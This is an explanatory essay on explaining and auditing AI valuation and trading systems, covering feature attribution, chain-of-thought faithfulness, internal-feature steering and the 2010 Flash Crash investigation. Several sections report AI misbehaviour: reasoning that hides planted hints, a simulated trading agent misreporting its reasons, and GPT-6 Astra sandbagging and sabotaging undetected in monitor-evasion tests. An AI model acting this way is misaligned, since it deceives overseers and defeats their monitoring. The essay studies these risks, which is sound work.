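Most trading programs in use probably don't learn the way Flo or the simulated speculators do. The Dutch firms the AFM examined mainly trained their models to make predictions from past data, and such models don't experiment with orders to see which are profitable. According to Hall, most of the firms thought reinforcement learning might be promising in future. He also understood that firms used deep learning to find new trading signals, then put them into simpler, more predictable programs.

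These simpler programs can still produce a price that nobody chose, as the flies book shows. The firms themselves may also learn from profit in a weak way. If developers keep the versions of a program that made money and drop the others, they may end up with one that profits from holding back or from triggering other firms' sales, without having looked for either. That selection would be much slower than Q-learning, and none of the studies described here tests whether it happens.

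Hall told British MPs in October 2025 that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time, according to Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said investors still used AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but the use of autonomous agents could rise rapidly, The Business Times reported. Michael Roberts, HSBC's head of corporate and institutional banking, said that October that banks might let agents execute trades in place of people within two years, according to Al Bayan's *وكلاء الذكاء الاصطناعي يتداولون في السندات قريباً*. He expected agents to trade bonds, but insisted that people remain part of the decision.

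## Explaining a valuation by its inputs

HSBC's Michael Roberts wants people to remain part of the decision when agents trade bonds. Those people will need some explanation of why a model values a bond as it does. One method, called feature attribution, divides the valuation among the model's inputs. It is by far the most common way to explain models that people can't read, according to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025). Its best-known version uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for the game theory problem of how to share a group's earnings among its members.

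### Dividing up a valuation

Suppose Model A values a flat at £450,000 based on its location and size. The model's average valuation is £300,000 for all flats, £360,000 for flats in the same location, and £330,000 for flats of the same size.

The flat is therefore worth 150 more than average, and the question is how much of this to credit to location. If someone learns the location first, the estimate rises by 60, and learning the size then adds 90. If they learn the size first, it adds 30 and the location then adds 120. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

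location: (60 + 120)/2 = 90

size: (90 + 30)/2 = 60

The two amounts add up to 150, because Shapley values always add up to the whole difference. They also give equal amounts to any two inputs that contribute equally.

With m inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

Σ [k!(m − k − 1)!/m!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, k is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the average valuation given only those inputs. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For the flat, both shares are 1/2. A model with 30 inputs has more than a billion sets of inputs, so programs usually estimate the sum from a sample. Exact values can take too long to compute for trading or fraud detection, as Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) note in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*.

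### Two models with the same explanation

Model B also values the flat at 450, but its averages for the location and the size are different.

| Information | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 300 |
| Location only | 360 | 390 |
| Size only | 330 | 360 |
| Both | 450 | 450 |
| Shapley value of location | 90 | 90 |
| Shapley value of size | 60 | 60 |

In Model B, location adds 90 and size adds 60 in either order. In Model A, size adds only 30 on its own but 90 once the location is known, perhaps because buyers in that district pay more for space. The explanation doesn't show this difference. A buyer who reads "60 for size" might conclude that the flat is worth 60 more than the average flat in its location. That is correct for Model B, but in Model A the gap is 90.

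Hall warned of this problem, describing a "many-to-many relationship" between neural networks and simplified interpretations of them. One interpretation can fit several models, and one model can have several interpretations. If an estate agent compares the flat only with others in the same location, Model A's starting point is 360 instead of 300. The explanation then attributes nothing to location and 90 to size. Both explanations are faithful to Model A, but they explain its valuation relative to different starting points.

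An analyst could tell the two models apart by also reporting the interaction between location and size, which is 450 − 360 − 330 + 300 = 60 in Model A and zero in Model B. But ten inputs can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, so a complete list of their interactions would be about as hard to read as many of the models that people want explained.

### Inputs that move together

Shapley values also depend on how the analyst treats the inputs that are left out. Suppose another model values flats by size alone, at 250 for a small flat and 350 for a large one. Half the flats in town are small with two rooms, and half are large with four. The average valuation is 300 across all flats. For a large flat, it is 350 when only the size is known, and also 350 when only the number of rooms is known, because every four-room flat is large. Size and rooms therefore each receive 25 of the 50 above the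 average, although the model never uses the number of rooms.

The analyst can avoid this by keeping the four rooms and drawing a size at random from all the flats in town. The average given four rooms is then 300, so size gets the full 50 and rooms get nothing. This describes the model's calculation better, but the analyst has to run the model on small flats with four rooms, which don't exist in this town. A more complicated model might produce absurd valuations for them. The choice matters in finance because many inputs move together, so an explanation could credit a bond's valuation partly to inflation even though the model used only interest rates.

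*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a similar problem in American courts, many of which use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused the program of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, because race is correlated with age and criminal history and could help to predict the scores for that reason alone. A formula can closely match a program's outputs while using different inputs, so she would call such formulas "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

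### Straight lines and comparable sales

Another common method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), approximates the model with a simple formula that holds only near the case in question. It makes many slightly altered versions of the flat, has the model value each one, and fits a weighted sum to the results. Suppose the model adds 3 for each extra square metre up to 80, and 5 for each one beyond that. For a flat of 70 square metres, LIME would find that each square metre adds about 3. Someone who used this to value a similar flat of 90 square metres would add about 60, while the model would add 80. Nothing in the formula shows that it stops working above 80 square metres. Evite and colleagues also mention concerns about LIME's stability.

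*Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) borrows a more familiar method from property valuers, who start from the known price of a similar home and adjust it for the differences. To explain a valuation of 480 for a flat of 90 square metres, it might start from a similar flat of 70 square metres that sold for 400, then add 30 for the first ten extra square metres and 50 for the next ten. Each adjustment follows the model, so the amount added per square metre can vary. In the paper's user study, people who received these explanations made more accurate estimates than those given unadjusted comparables or straight-line adjustments.

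Unlike Shapley values, comparables also give the user a sale price to check, but they are less useful for an unusual asset, such as a company with no close competitors.

### Does seeing the rule help?

All these methods rest on the assumption that people judge a valuation better when they can see what produced it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated apartment prices, mostly at real price levels for New York's Upper West Side, with help from a model that was just a weighted sum.

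In the main design, some participants had a version of the model with two inputs, bathrooms and floor area, and others had a version with eight. About half of each group could see the weights, which were $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot in the two-input version. The rest saw only the prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

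People who saw the weights of the two-input version were best at predicting the model's output. But they followed the model no more closely than people who used the eight-input version with hidden weights, even though following it more closely would have improved their estimates.

The researchers also made up an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model valued much too highly because it gave bathrooms a large weight. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The result was the same when the researchers scaled the prices down to typical American levels. It disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants made their own estimates before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, but a warning about the unusual combination of rooms removed it. The researchers think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment.

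Even readable weights can be confusing when inputs overlap. The eight-input version gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms to adjust for its overlap with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Some participants may have taken this for an error.

The visible weights did help the researchers work out which apartments the model would overvalue. A readable rule may therefore be more useful for finding a model's weaknesses before a firm uses it than for approving its valuations one by one.

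### Newer experiments

Recent studies have tested the kinds of explanation that firms attach to opaque models. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 421 Americans to estimate the prices of houses in Iowa, first on their own and then with a model's help. Their average error fell by 5.96 percentage points with the model's valuation alone and by 5.88 points with Shapley values added, so the explanation made practically no difference.

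Another group also saw highlights on the inputs that gave the model useful information missing from people's own guesses, and their error fell by 6.94 points. The researchers had created this advantage by disguising two inputs as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", which the model could use but people could not interpret. When the model lacked those inputs, error fell by only 5.31 points with the highlights. The experiment suggests that explanations should concentrate on what a person doesn't already know, though that would be harder to identify in a real market.

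In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) compared importance scores with counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would alter the output, such as "with 120 square metres, the model would value this house above 400". They also tested counterfactuals that give a range, such as "between 110 and 130 square metres". Among 236 participants, those who saw ranges estimated house prices better than those who saw no explanation. Neither importance scores nor single counterfactuals produced a clear improvement. However, the differences between the three types of explanation were not statistically significant, so Röber and colleagues' claim that ranges are superior is too strong.

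The participants then predicted the model's output for new houses, and none of the explanations improved their predictions. The ranges did make people more willing to let the model decide when they had full details of the house. This was sensible because the model was usually more accurate than they were, but it would be harmful if the model were badly wrong.

Most people have some intuition about what a house is worth, but not about a chart of market data. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed intuition altogether by giving 200 people artificial charts with the parts that had supposedly determined an AI's decision highlighted. The researchers had built the decision rule themselves, so they knew exactly how faithful each highlight was. Participants practised on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more.

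Participants predicted the AI's decisions less well when the highlights were 70% correct than when they were fully correct, but their accuracy fell no further at 55%. Even with fully correct highlights, only some participants did much better than chance. Some who predicted the decisions accurately still described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. A trader could also learn when a model tends to buy but be wrong about why, and could then mispredict it when the market changes.

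None of these experiments used professional traders, but financial expertise does not guarantee that people will understand an explanation. Evite and colleagues interviewed 20 people who worked with AI in or for financial firms, mostly in Europe. One had shown charts of Shapley values to a bank's business staff, who could not understand them because they were used to regression coefficients. He had to translate the charts by hand into simple descriptions of how each factor affected the result. Another used language models to put Shapley values into plainer words, which adds the risk that a description will sound plausible but misrepresent the values.

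### Models simple enough to read

Rudin argues that important decisions should rely on models people can understand, not on opaque models that need separate explanations. If an explanation matched a model perfectly, she says, it could replace the model. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and users don't know which ones.

This objection works well against methods such as LIME, which build a simplified substitute for the model, but less well against Shapley values, which do not try to reproduce it. In the example of the flat, 90 for location is exactly right as an average over the two orders. However, a reader may mistake it for something else, such as the amount the flat would lose in an average location.

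Rudin's main example is a set of three rules that predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. In one Florida county, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Short rules also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

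COMPAS is an imperfect example, though, because experts designed it by hand and Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner published it. Her work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid is more relevant to trained models. The performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped her team find false assumptions and errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

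### What simplicity costs

Banks have long used scorecards, which add or subtract points for facts about a borrower. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) found that a basic scorecard did surprisingly well against gradient boosting and other advanced methods on public credit data. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) likewise concluded that an opaque model did not seem necessary for data from FICO, the American credit-scoring company, but left open whether this was true elsewhere in finance.

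*Towards Global Explanations for Credit Risk Scoring* (2018), a paper about models at the Spanish bank BBVA, takes the opposite view. It argues that logistic regression, the standard readable method, loses accuracy because it misses non-linear patterns. It proposes training a readable copy of the opaque model and using the copy to make decisions. The copy may still be less accurate than the original, but the bank doesn't have to check whether it faithfully explains the original, because the original is no longer in use.

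Even a very small loss of accuracy could matter in trading. Suppose a model predicts whether a price will rise or fall, and each trade wins or loses 1 and costs 0.02 to make. If the model is right 52% of the time, it earns an average of 0.52 − 0.48 − 0.02 = 0.02 per trade. If its accuracy falls to 51%, it earns 0.51 − 0.49 − 0.02 = 0.

A more complex model won't necessarily provide that extra point, as the regression with 12,000 features showed. Hall thinks it is less dangerous for firms to use deep learning only to find signals and leave the trading to simpler programs. Rudin's position is similar, since she accepts opaque models as research tools.

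The people Evite and colleagues interviewed generally treated accuracy and regulatory compliance, which often included a duty to explain decisions, as requirements a system had to meet first. After that, how easy the system was to understand helped determine whether people would use it. The study does not measure how much accuracy firms give up for models that are easier to understand. One respondent said an opaque credit model had helped a bank in Asia expand its credit card base by 40%. The model used unconventional data, such as how often customers logged in to the bank's app, so a model that was easier to understand might have produced much of that growth with the same data.

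Rudin suggests banning opaque models for certain important decisions when an equally accurate readable one exists. Her milder proposal is to make organisations that introduce an opaque model report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The report would show what managers gained by choosing a complex model over a simpler one, which fits Hall's view that they are responsible for any harm caused by the difference. A firm that preferred its opaque model might not try hard to build a good readable one. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to discourage this, but critics without access to a trading firm's data would struggle to show that it could have done better.

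## A model's stated reasons and its internal concepts

A firm that keeps an opaque model can look for explanations other than a list of how much each input contributed. If it uses a language model, it can ask the model why it valued a bond at 96. The reply will be in plain English and will probably make sense, unlike a chart of Shapley values, which a bank's business staff could not understand. However, the reply may be wrong about how the model reached that value.

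### Why a good reason may not be the real one

A language model writes its reasons fragment by fragment, like the rest of its text. If it gives the valuation before the reasons, it computes the reasons from text that already contains the number 96. The most likely continuation is the kind of reason people usually give for such a number, regardless of how the model arrived at that number.

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is better evidence, because the network takes in the reasoning when it computes the answer. But it also takes in the original prompt, so a fact in the prompt can change the answer without appearing in the reasoning. Suppose the prompt mentions that a well-known fund paid 96 for the bond last week. The model could copy that figure, then write three sensible paragraphs about interest rates and default risk that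 conclude the bond is worth 96 and don't mention the fund.

A model's fluent explanation can support the opposite of its conclusion. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, asked Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, how a housing crisis would affect the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills. It answered that nervous investors would rush to buy the bills and push the rate up. Heavy buying would lower the rate, because it raises the price of a bill, and a buyer who pays more for the same repayment earns a lower return. An expert would notice the mistake, but someone who checked only whether the reasons sounded relevant might not.

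### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test whether a model's reasoning is faithful by changing the input and checking whether the reasoning mentions the change. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a common version, in which a model answers a multiple-choice question and then answers it again with an added hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". The hinted option is chosen at random from those the model did not pick. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, so a complete account of its reasons would mention the hint. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers switch to the hinted option, and the reasoning mentions the professor in 120 of those 200. The faithfulness score is 60%, and the 800 answers that did not switch to the hinted option are left out.

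*Lie to Me* (2026) ran hint tests on models from several families. Three of the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning 93% to 98% of the time, but in their final answers only 0% to 5% of the time. A firm that stores only its agent's answers would therefore lose most of the evidence. Across all families, models were less likely to acknowledge hints that applied social pressure than hints that involved breaking a rule.

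The scores are rough. *Lie to Me* used two automatic methods to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged a hint. They gave overall results of 69.7% and 82.6%, and their results differed most for hints that could lead a model to try to please the user.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to reconsider option C and find a good argument for it. The written argument would then have helped produce the answer, even though it left out what prompted it. This is a reasonable defence of the reasoning as a partial account, but a supervisor who wants to know whether an agent copied another fund's price needs to know what prompted the argument.

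In a 2023 simulation, a language model acting as a trader also misreported its reasons for a trade. Xia and colleagues suggest that developers of trading agents keep structured logs of decisions and tie the agents' explanations to what the agents observed. Such a log could prove that an agent had read the other fund's price before it traded, but not that the price affected the trade.

### GPT-6 Astra

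Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model's monitorability was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect misbehaviour, here by reading the chain of thought. Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include anything incriminating. In tests that pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. The model's system card called the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

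OpenAI pointed out that these findings came largely from tests that instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. OpenAI had also found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text. So there is no evidence that Astra conceals its reasons when it values a bond. But the better a model can conceal its reasons, the less a firm learns from reading the model's reasoning and finding nothing wrong.

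Part of the concern is about Astra's use of looped Transformers, which run their internal activity through the same layers several times, so the model can do more of its work without writing anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper that described chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" safeguard. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading what they write.

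### Finding a concept inside a network

Another way is to look at the network's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes an input. Researchers try to find a direction in these numbers that stands for a concept. *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes a simple method of subtracting the average activations for one kind of text from the average for another. If a layer produces only two numbers, which average (4, 5) for texts about inflation and (1, 1) for other texts, the direction for inflation is the difference, (3, 4).

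To measure how strongly a new text activates the concept, a researcher multiplies each of the text's activations by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. A text with activations (2, 3) scores 3 × 2 + 4 × 3 = 18, which is between the averages of 7 for other texts and 32 for texts about inflation.

A high score shows that the network contains information about inflation, but the network may not use that information. To test whether it does, researchers steer the network, changing its activations but not the prompt. Adding (3, 4) to the activations (1, 1) gives (4, 5), as if the text were about inflation. If this makes the model forecast higher interest rates, and random changes of the same size don't, the direction can affect the forecast.

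This method finds only concepts that the researcher already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder can suggest others. It is a separate network that rewrites the activations x as a much longer list h, from which it then tries to reconstruct them. If x′ is the reconstruction, training minimises

‖x − x′‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the sizes of the entries in h, weighted by λ, and it pushes most entries to zero. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), which applies the method to finance, explains that this sparsity encourages each entry, or feature, to respond to a single concept. People (or another language model) still have to work out what each feature means, and they can get it wrong.

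### Scanning a forecaster

Chen and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features on Gemma-2-9B and matched 7,278 of them to 46 economic topics. They checked these labels by steering the model. For example, when they strengthened the features for derivatives, the model responded to a neutral request for three financial concepts with words such as "option" and "straddle".

They then gave the model articles from the Wall Street Journal and asked whether each would raise or lower a particular economic variable. A feature's contribution to the forecast was its activation z multiplied by the forecast's sensitivity to it:

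z × ∂ℓ/∂z, where ℓ = log(probability of "increase" / probability of "decrease")

If z is 10 and each extra unit of z raises ℓ by 0.03, the contribution is about 0.3. Topics in corporate finance made up 61% of the total contributions to forecasts of business investment, which seems sensible.

The model also had to state how much each topic mattered, so the researchers could compare its account with the scan. They report a "stark disconnect" in their abstract, but their results are more mixed. The two accounts agreed fairly well for some variables, but for four, including the Treasury bill rate, the correlation was not statistically significant. Even a high correlation would be weak evidence about a single forecast, because the researchers averaged over many articles. The scan is also only an approximation, so its errors may explain some of the disagreement.

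Steering could correct the Treasury bill forecasts for 2008, when the model predicted that rates would rise and professional forecasters predicted that they would fall. Strengthening a feature linked to quantitative easing, in which central banks buy bonds to lower interest rates, brought the model's forecasts close to the professionals'. But the researchers already knew what had happened in 2008, and a firm in a new crisis would not know which concept to strengthen.

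Another experiment suggests that firms that control their agents with written instructions may get effects they did not intend. A model had to choose between two equally risky projects with net present values of $12 million and $7 million. When the researchers told it to be more and more averse to risk, it eventually chose the $7 million project. The instruction had also weakened the model's internal concepts related to capital budgeting, which it was not meant to affect. When the researchers instead strengthened a single internal feature for risk aversion, the model chose the $12 million project at every strength they tried.

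### How much a model likes Bitcoin

*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) draws on 1.9 billion data points from language models' outputs. The models favoured Western companies and penalised defence and pharmaceutical firms, and larger models were more biased. If these preferences affect valuations, agents built on different models could misprice the same shares in the same direction.

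In *Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models*, Wu (2026) asked nine models to rank eight assets, including cash, gold and Bitcoin. Bitcoin's average rank was 5.0 when the models were asked which assets were most reliable as money, 1.5 when asked about a crisis with capital controls, and 1.2 when asked what an autonomous economic agent should use. An invented asset called "Bitstone" with Bitcoin's properties ranked about as high as Bitcoin, so the models were responding mainly to the properties and not the name. An auditor who asked only one of these questions could conclude that the models favor Bitcoin or that they rank it poorly, depending on the question.

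Wu then searched inside Gemma 3 27B, a larger Google model, and found a feature that responded to Bitcoin but not to other cryptocurrencies or to traditional finance. To see whether the feature affected advice, Wu had the model divide a budget among nine assets for 324 imaginary investors.

| Bitcoin feature | Average share in Bitcoin | Average share in all crypto |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 3.9% | 16.2% |
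| Unchanged | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Amplified | 13.7% | 23.6% |

Amplifying the feature mostly moved money into Bitcoin from other crypto assets. None of the 50 random features Wu tested for comparison had as large an effect.

A version of Gemma 3 with fewer than half as many parameters also had a feature for Bitcoin, but steering that feature worked hardly better than steering random ones. Finding a concept inside a model therefore doesn't show that the concept can change the model's decisions. Even in the larger model, Wu showed only that the feature can change the advice when someone steers it, not that the model relies on it otherwise.

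Wu argues that an auditor who sees only the model's recommendations can't detect this susceptibility, because the altered model still writes fluent advice. The auditor would need access to the activations, as for the similar tests in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), and an outsider can't get that access to a closed model unless its vendor cooperates. An ordinary customer of a closed model can't alter its activations either, so the danger is probably greatest from insiders. If an insider did amplify the feature, an auditor with older recommendations for the same investors could notice that the model now recommended more Bitcoin, but couldn't tell why.

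### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

People already have the concepts of inflation, risk aversion and Bitcoin, but a model that valued assets better than any person might use concepts nobody has thought of. The best test of whether people could learn such concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. It also makes a kind of valuation when it estimates from each position how the game is likely to end.

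McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts inside the program, although it had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not have. Before AlphaZero moves, it explores many possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones and looked for a direction v such that, at every step,

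v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ is the set of activations in the preferred continuation and z⁻ is the set in a worse one. If AlphaZero chose its plan because the plan increased some concept, v should represent that concept. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Many directions may satisfy these conditions, so the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves out most irrelevant activations. In an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), they tested the method on known concepts and found that strengthening a concept's direction could help AlphaZero solve puzzles about that concept.

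The researchers tried to teach each direction's concept to an early version of AlphaZero that did not yet know it, and eliminated the 97.6% of directions that were useless for teaching. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts did not fit AlphaZero's games better than human games, which left fewer than 2 in 100 of the original directions.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part in the lessons. Each first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, without explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lessons and 24 of about 52 afterwards. All four improved, one from 0 to 5 out of 12 and another only from 6 to 7. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same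 on 3 and worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then moved it to that square. The advance weakened Black's king so much that White could later sacrifice the queen. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" after seeing it. He had failed all four puzzles on this concept at first, but then solved two of four new ones.

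Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. No comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero games, so the players may have improved partly because they had learned to expect strange moves. The researchers think this is less likely for players who constantly look for such moves. They also counted a puzzle as solved only if the player's answer matched AlphaZero's.

Even so, the study is good evidence that people can sometimes understand a superhuman valuation. It doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the players saw only concepts that had already passed the tests. The researchers also tried to describe the concepts in words but couldn't do so fully. A supervisor would therefore find it hard to justify a fine with such a concept, even though a player can win with it.

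### Why markets are harder to learn from

A chess player who doubts AlphaZero's plan can play it through. The rules never change, the board shows everything that matters, and other strong programs can check the result. A trading model's concept is harder to test. Suppose it correctly predicts whether a price will rise or fall 52% of the time. A pupil who applies it perfectly will be right in 52 trades out of 100 on average, while one who has misunderstood it completely may be right in 50. Over 2,500 trades, random guessing gives 50% correct with a standard error of one percentage point, so a 52% success rate is two standard errors better than guessing. The good pupil would need about that many trades to show convincingly that she had learned anything, which would take ten years at one trade per trading day.

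The market may also change because people have learned the concept. AlphaZero's bishop move is just as good after every grandmaster knows it, but if a concept shows that a share trading at 100 is worth 105, traders who learn it will buy until the price is close to 105, and those who learn it later will earn almost nothing from it. A concept about other traders can even become false. Suppose a model detects that funds sell at the end of each month and that prices recover the next day. Once enough traders buy early to profit from the recovery, prices recover before the end of the month, and anyone who follows the original rule buys too late. Xia and colleagues list this decay of strategies among the main difficulties for trading agents. It also gives firms a strong reason to keep their models' findings secret.

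A supervisor doesn't need to make money from a concept, so a concept that is no longer profitable could still help her explain last year's prices. Explaining today's prices would be harder, because a trading firm would probably retrain its model as soon as the old concepts stopped making money. AlphaZero, by contrast, stayed the same while the researchers extracted its concepts and taught them.

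## What an audit of a trading or pricing system can establish

An audit is an examination of a system by someone who neither built it nor runs it, such as a firm's internal auditor, a supervisor or an expert working for a court. The auditor can look at records of the orders the system sent, its code and trained parameters, the data it learned from, its behaviour in tests, and how the firm supervises it. What an outsider can learn depends on what the firm kept, because it may have retrained or deleted the model behind last year's prices before anyone asks about them. Supervisors have the longest experience with order records, and they have seldom studied any as closely as those from the flash crash of 6 May 2010.

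### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervise American futures and securities markets. Much of it concerns the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index.

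At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The program was set to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders were among the first buyers but soon began selling too. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely by passing the same ones back and forth, and added only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

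A program that sells a fixed share of recent volume can't distinguish real demand from fast traders passing contracts among themselves. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, a program with a 9% rule sells about 900 in the next. If fast traders then raise volume to 80,000 by trading with each other, it sells about 7,200, even though no new buyer has arrived. An eightfold rise is realistic, since *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) found that volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day.

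By 2:45:28, buyers' waiting orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. The exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. The E-mini then began to recover, but many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place in over 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Some of the sales came from small investors' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a chosen point.

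### Five months to an explanation

The exchanges recorded these trades as they happened, but investigators had to collect and match the records. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) appeared twelve days after the crash and warned that its findings might change because data collection was not standardised or fully automated. The final report is dated 30 September, 147 days after the crash.

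The investigators interviewed market participants as well as studying the data, according to Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC (ThinkAdvisor, *Schapiro, Kanjorski Comment on Flash Crash Report*, 2010). An order record can show that a firm stopped buying at 2:44, but not whether it had reached a risk limit, distrusted its data or expected prices to fall further. In 2010 the investigators could ask someone at the firm. If trained agents had made those decisions, people at the firm could have described the limits they had set, but perhaps not why the agents stopped buying within them.

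Even with the records and interviews, people disagreed about what the report had established. Mother Jones (2010) reported that a large sell order had caused the crash. On the same day, a CFTC commissioner said that "there was no one culprit" and described a market already nervous about Europe and short of buyers (Chilton 2010, *Crash Cart*). Waddell & Reed, which the press had identified as the seller, said it was one of perhaps 250 firms trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market (CNNMoney 2010).

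Economists disagreed too. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. They found that these traders were much more likely than ordinary market makers to take the last 100 contracts available at a price just before the price moved. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) lists several other explanations. One is that trading against well-informed traders had become increasingly risky in the hours before the crash. Another is a feedback loop in which falling liquidity makes prices less informative, which reduces liquidity further. *Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017) cites an estimate that earlier trades triggered 95% of the trading at the crash's peak.

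Several of these accounts could be true together. A large sale may have started the fall, a shortage of buyers may have allowed it, and fast traders may have sped it up. To say how much each factor mattered, an investigator would have to know what would have happened without it. Calvano and colleagues could find that out for their pricing programs by rerunning the market, but nobody can rerun 6 May without the mutual fund's order.

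### Navinder Sarao's orders

In February 2015, almost five years after the crash, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in Hounslow, west London. He had used a program to spoof the market, which means placing orders to mislead other traders rather than to trade. The program kept four to six very large sell orders in the E-mini's order book, starting at least three or four price steps above the best offer, and moved them with the market so that they hardly ever traded. Other traders saw what looked like heavy supply and lowered their prices, which let Sarao buy cheaply. He made at least $12.8 million from the scheme, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*.

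CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes Sarao's trading on the day of the crash. His program ran for more than four hours and 25 minutes and changed its orders over 81,000 times, but only 81 contracts traded. The orders made up 20% to 29% of the sell side of the order book.

A record of trades would contain almost no sign of this. The data that Kirilenko and colleagues used listed each transaction and the accounts involved, but not orders that were cancelled before they traded. Anyone studying those data could examine high-frequency traders in detail and still miss a person who influenced the market mainly through orders that did not trade. An auditor therefore needs a record of every order, change and cancellation, and the account each came from. The regulators had noticed the imbalance between buy and sell orders in their first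 report, within two weeks, but they took years to charge anyone over it.

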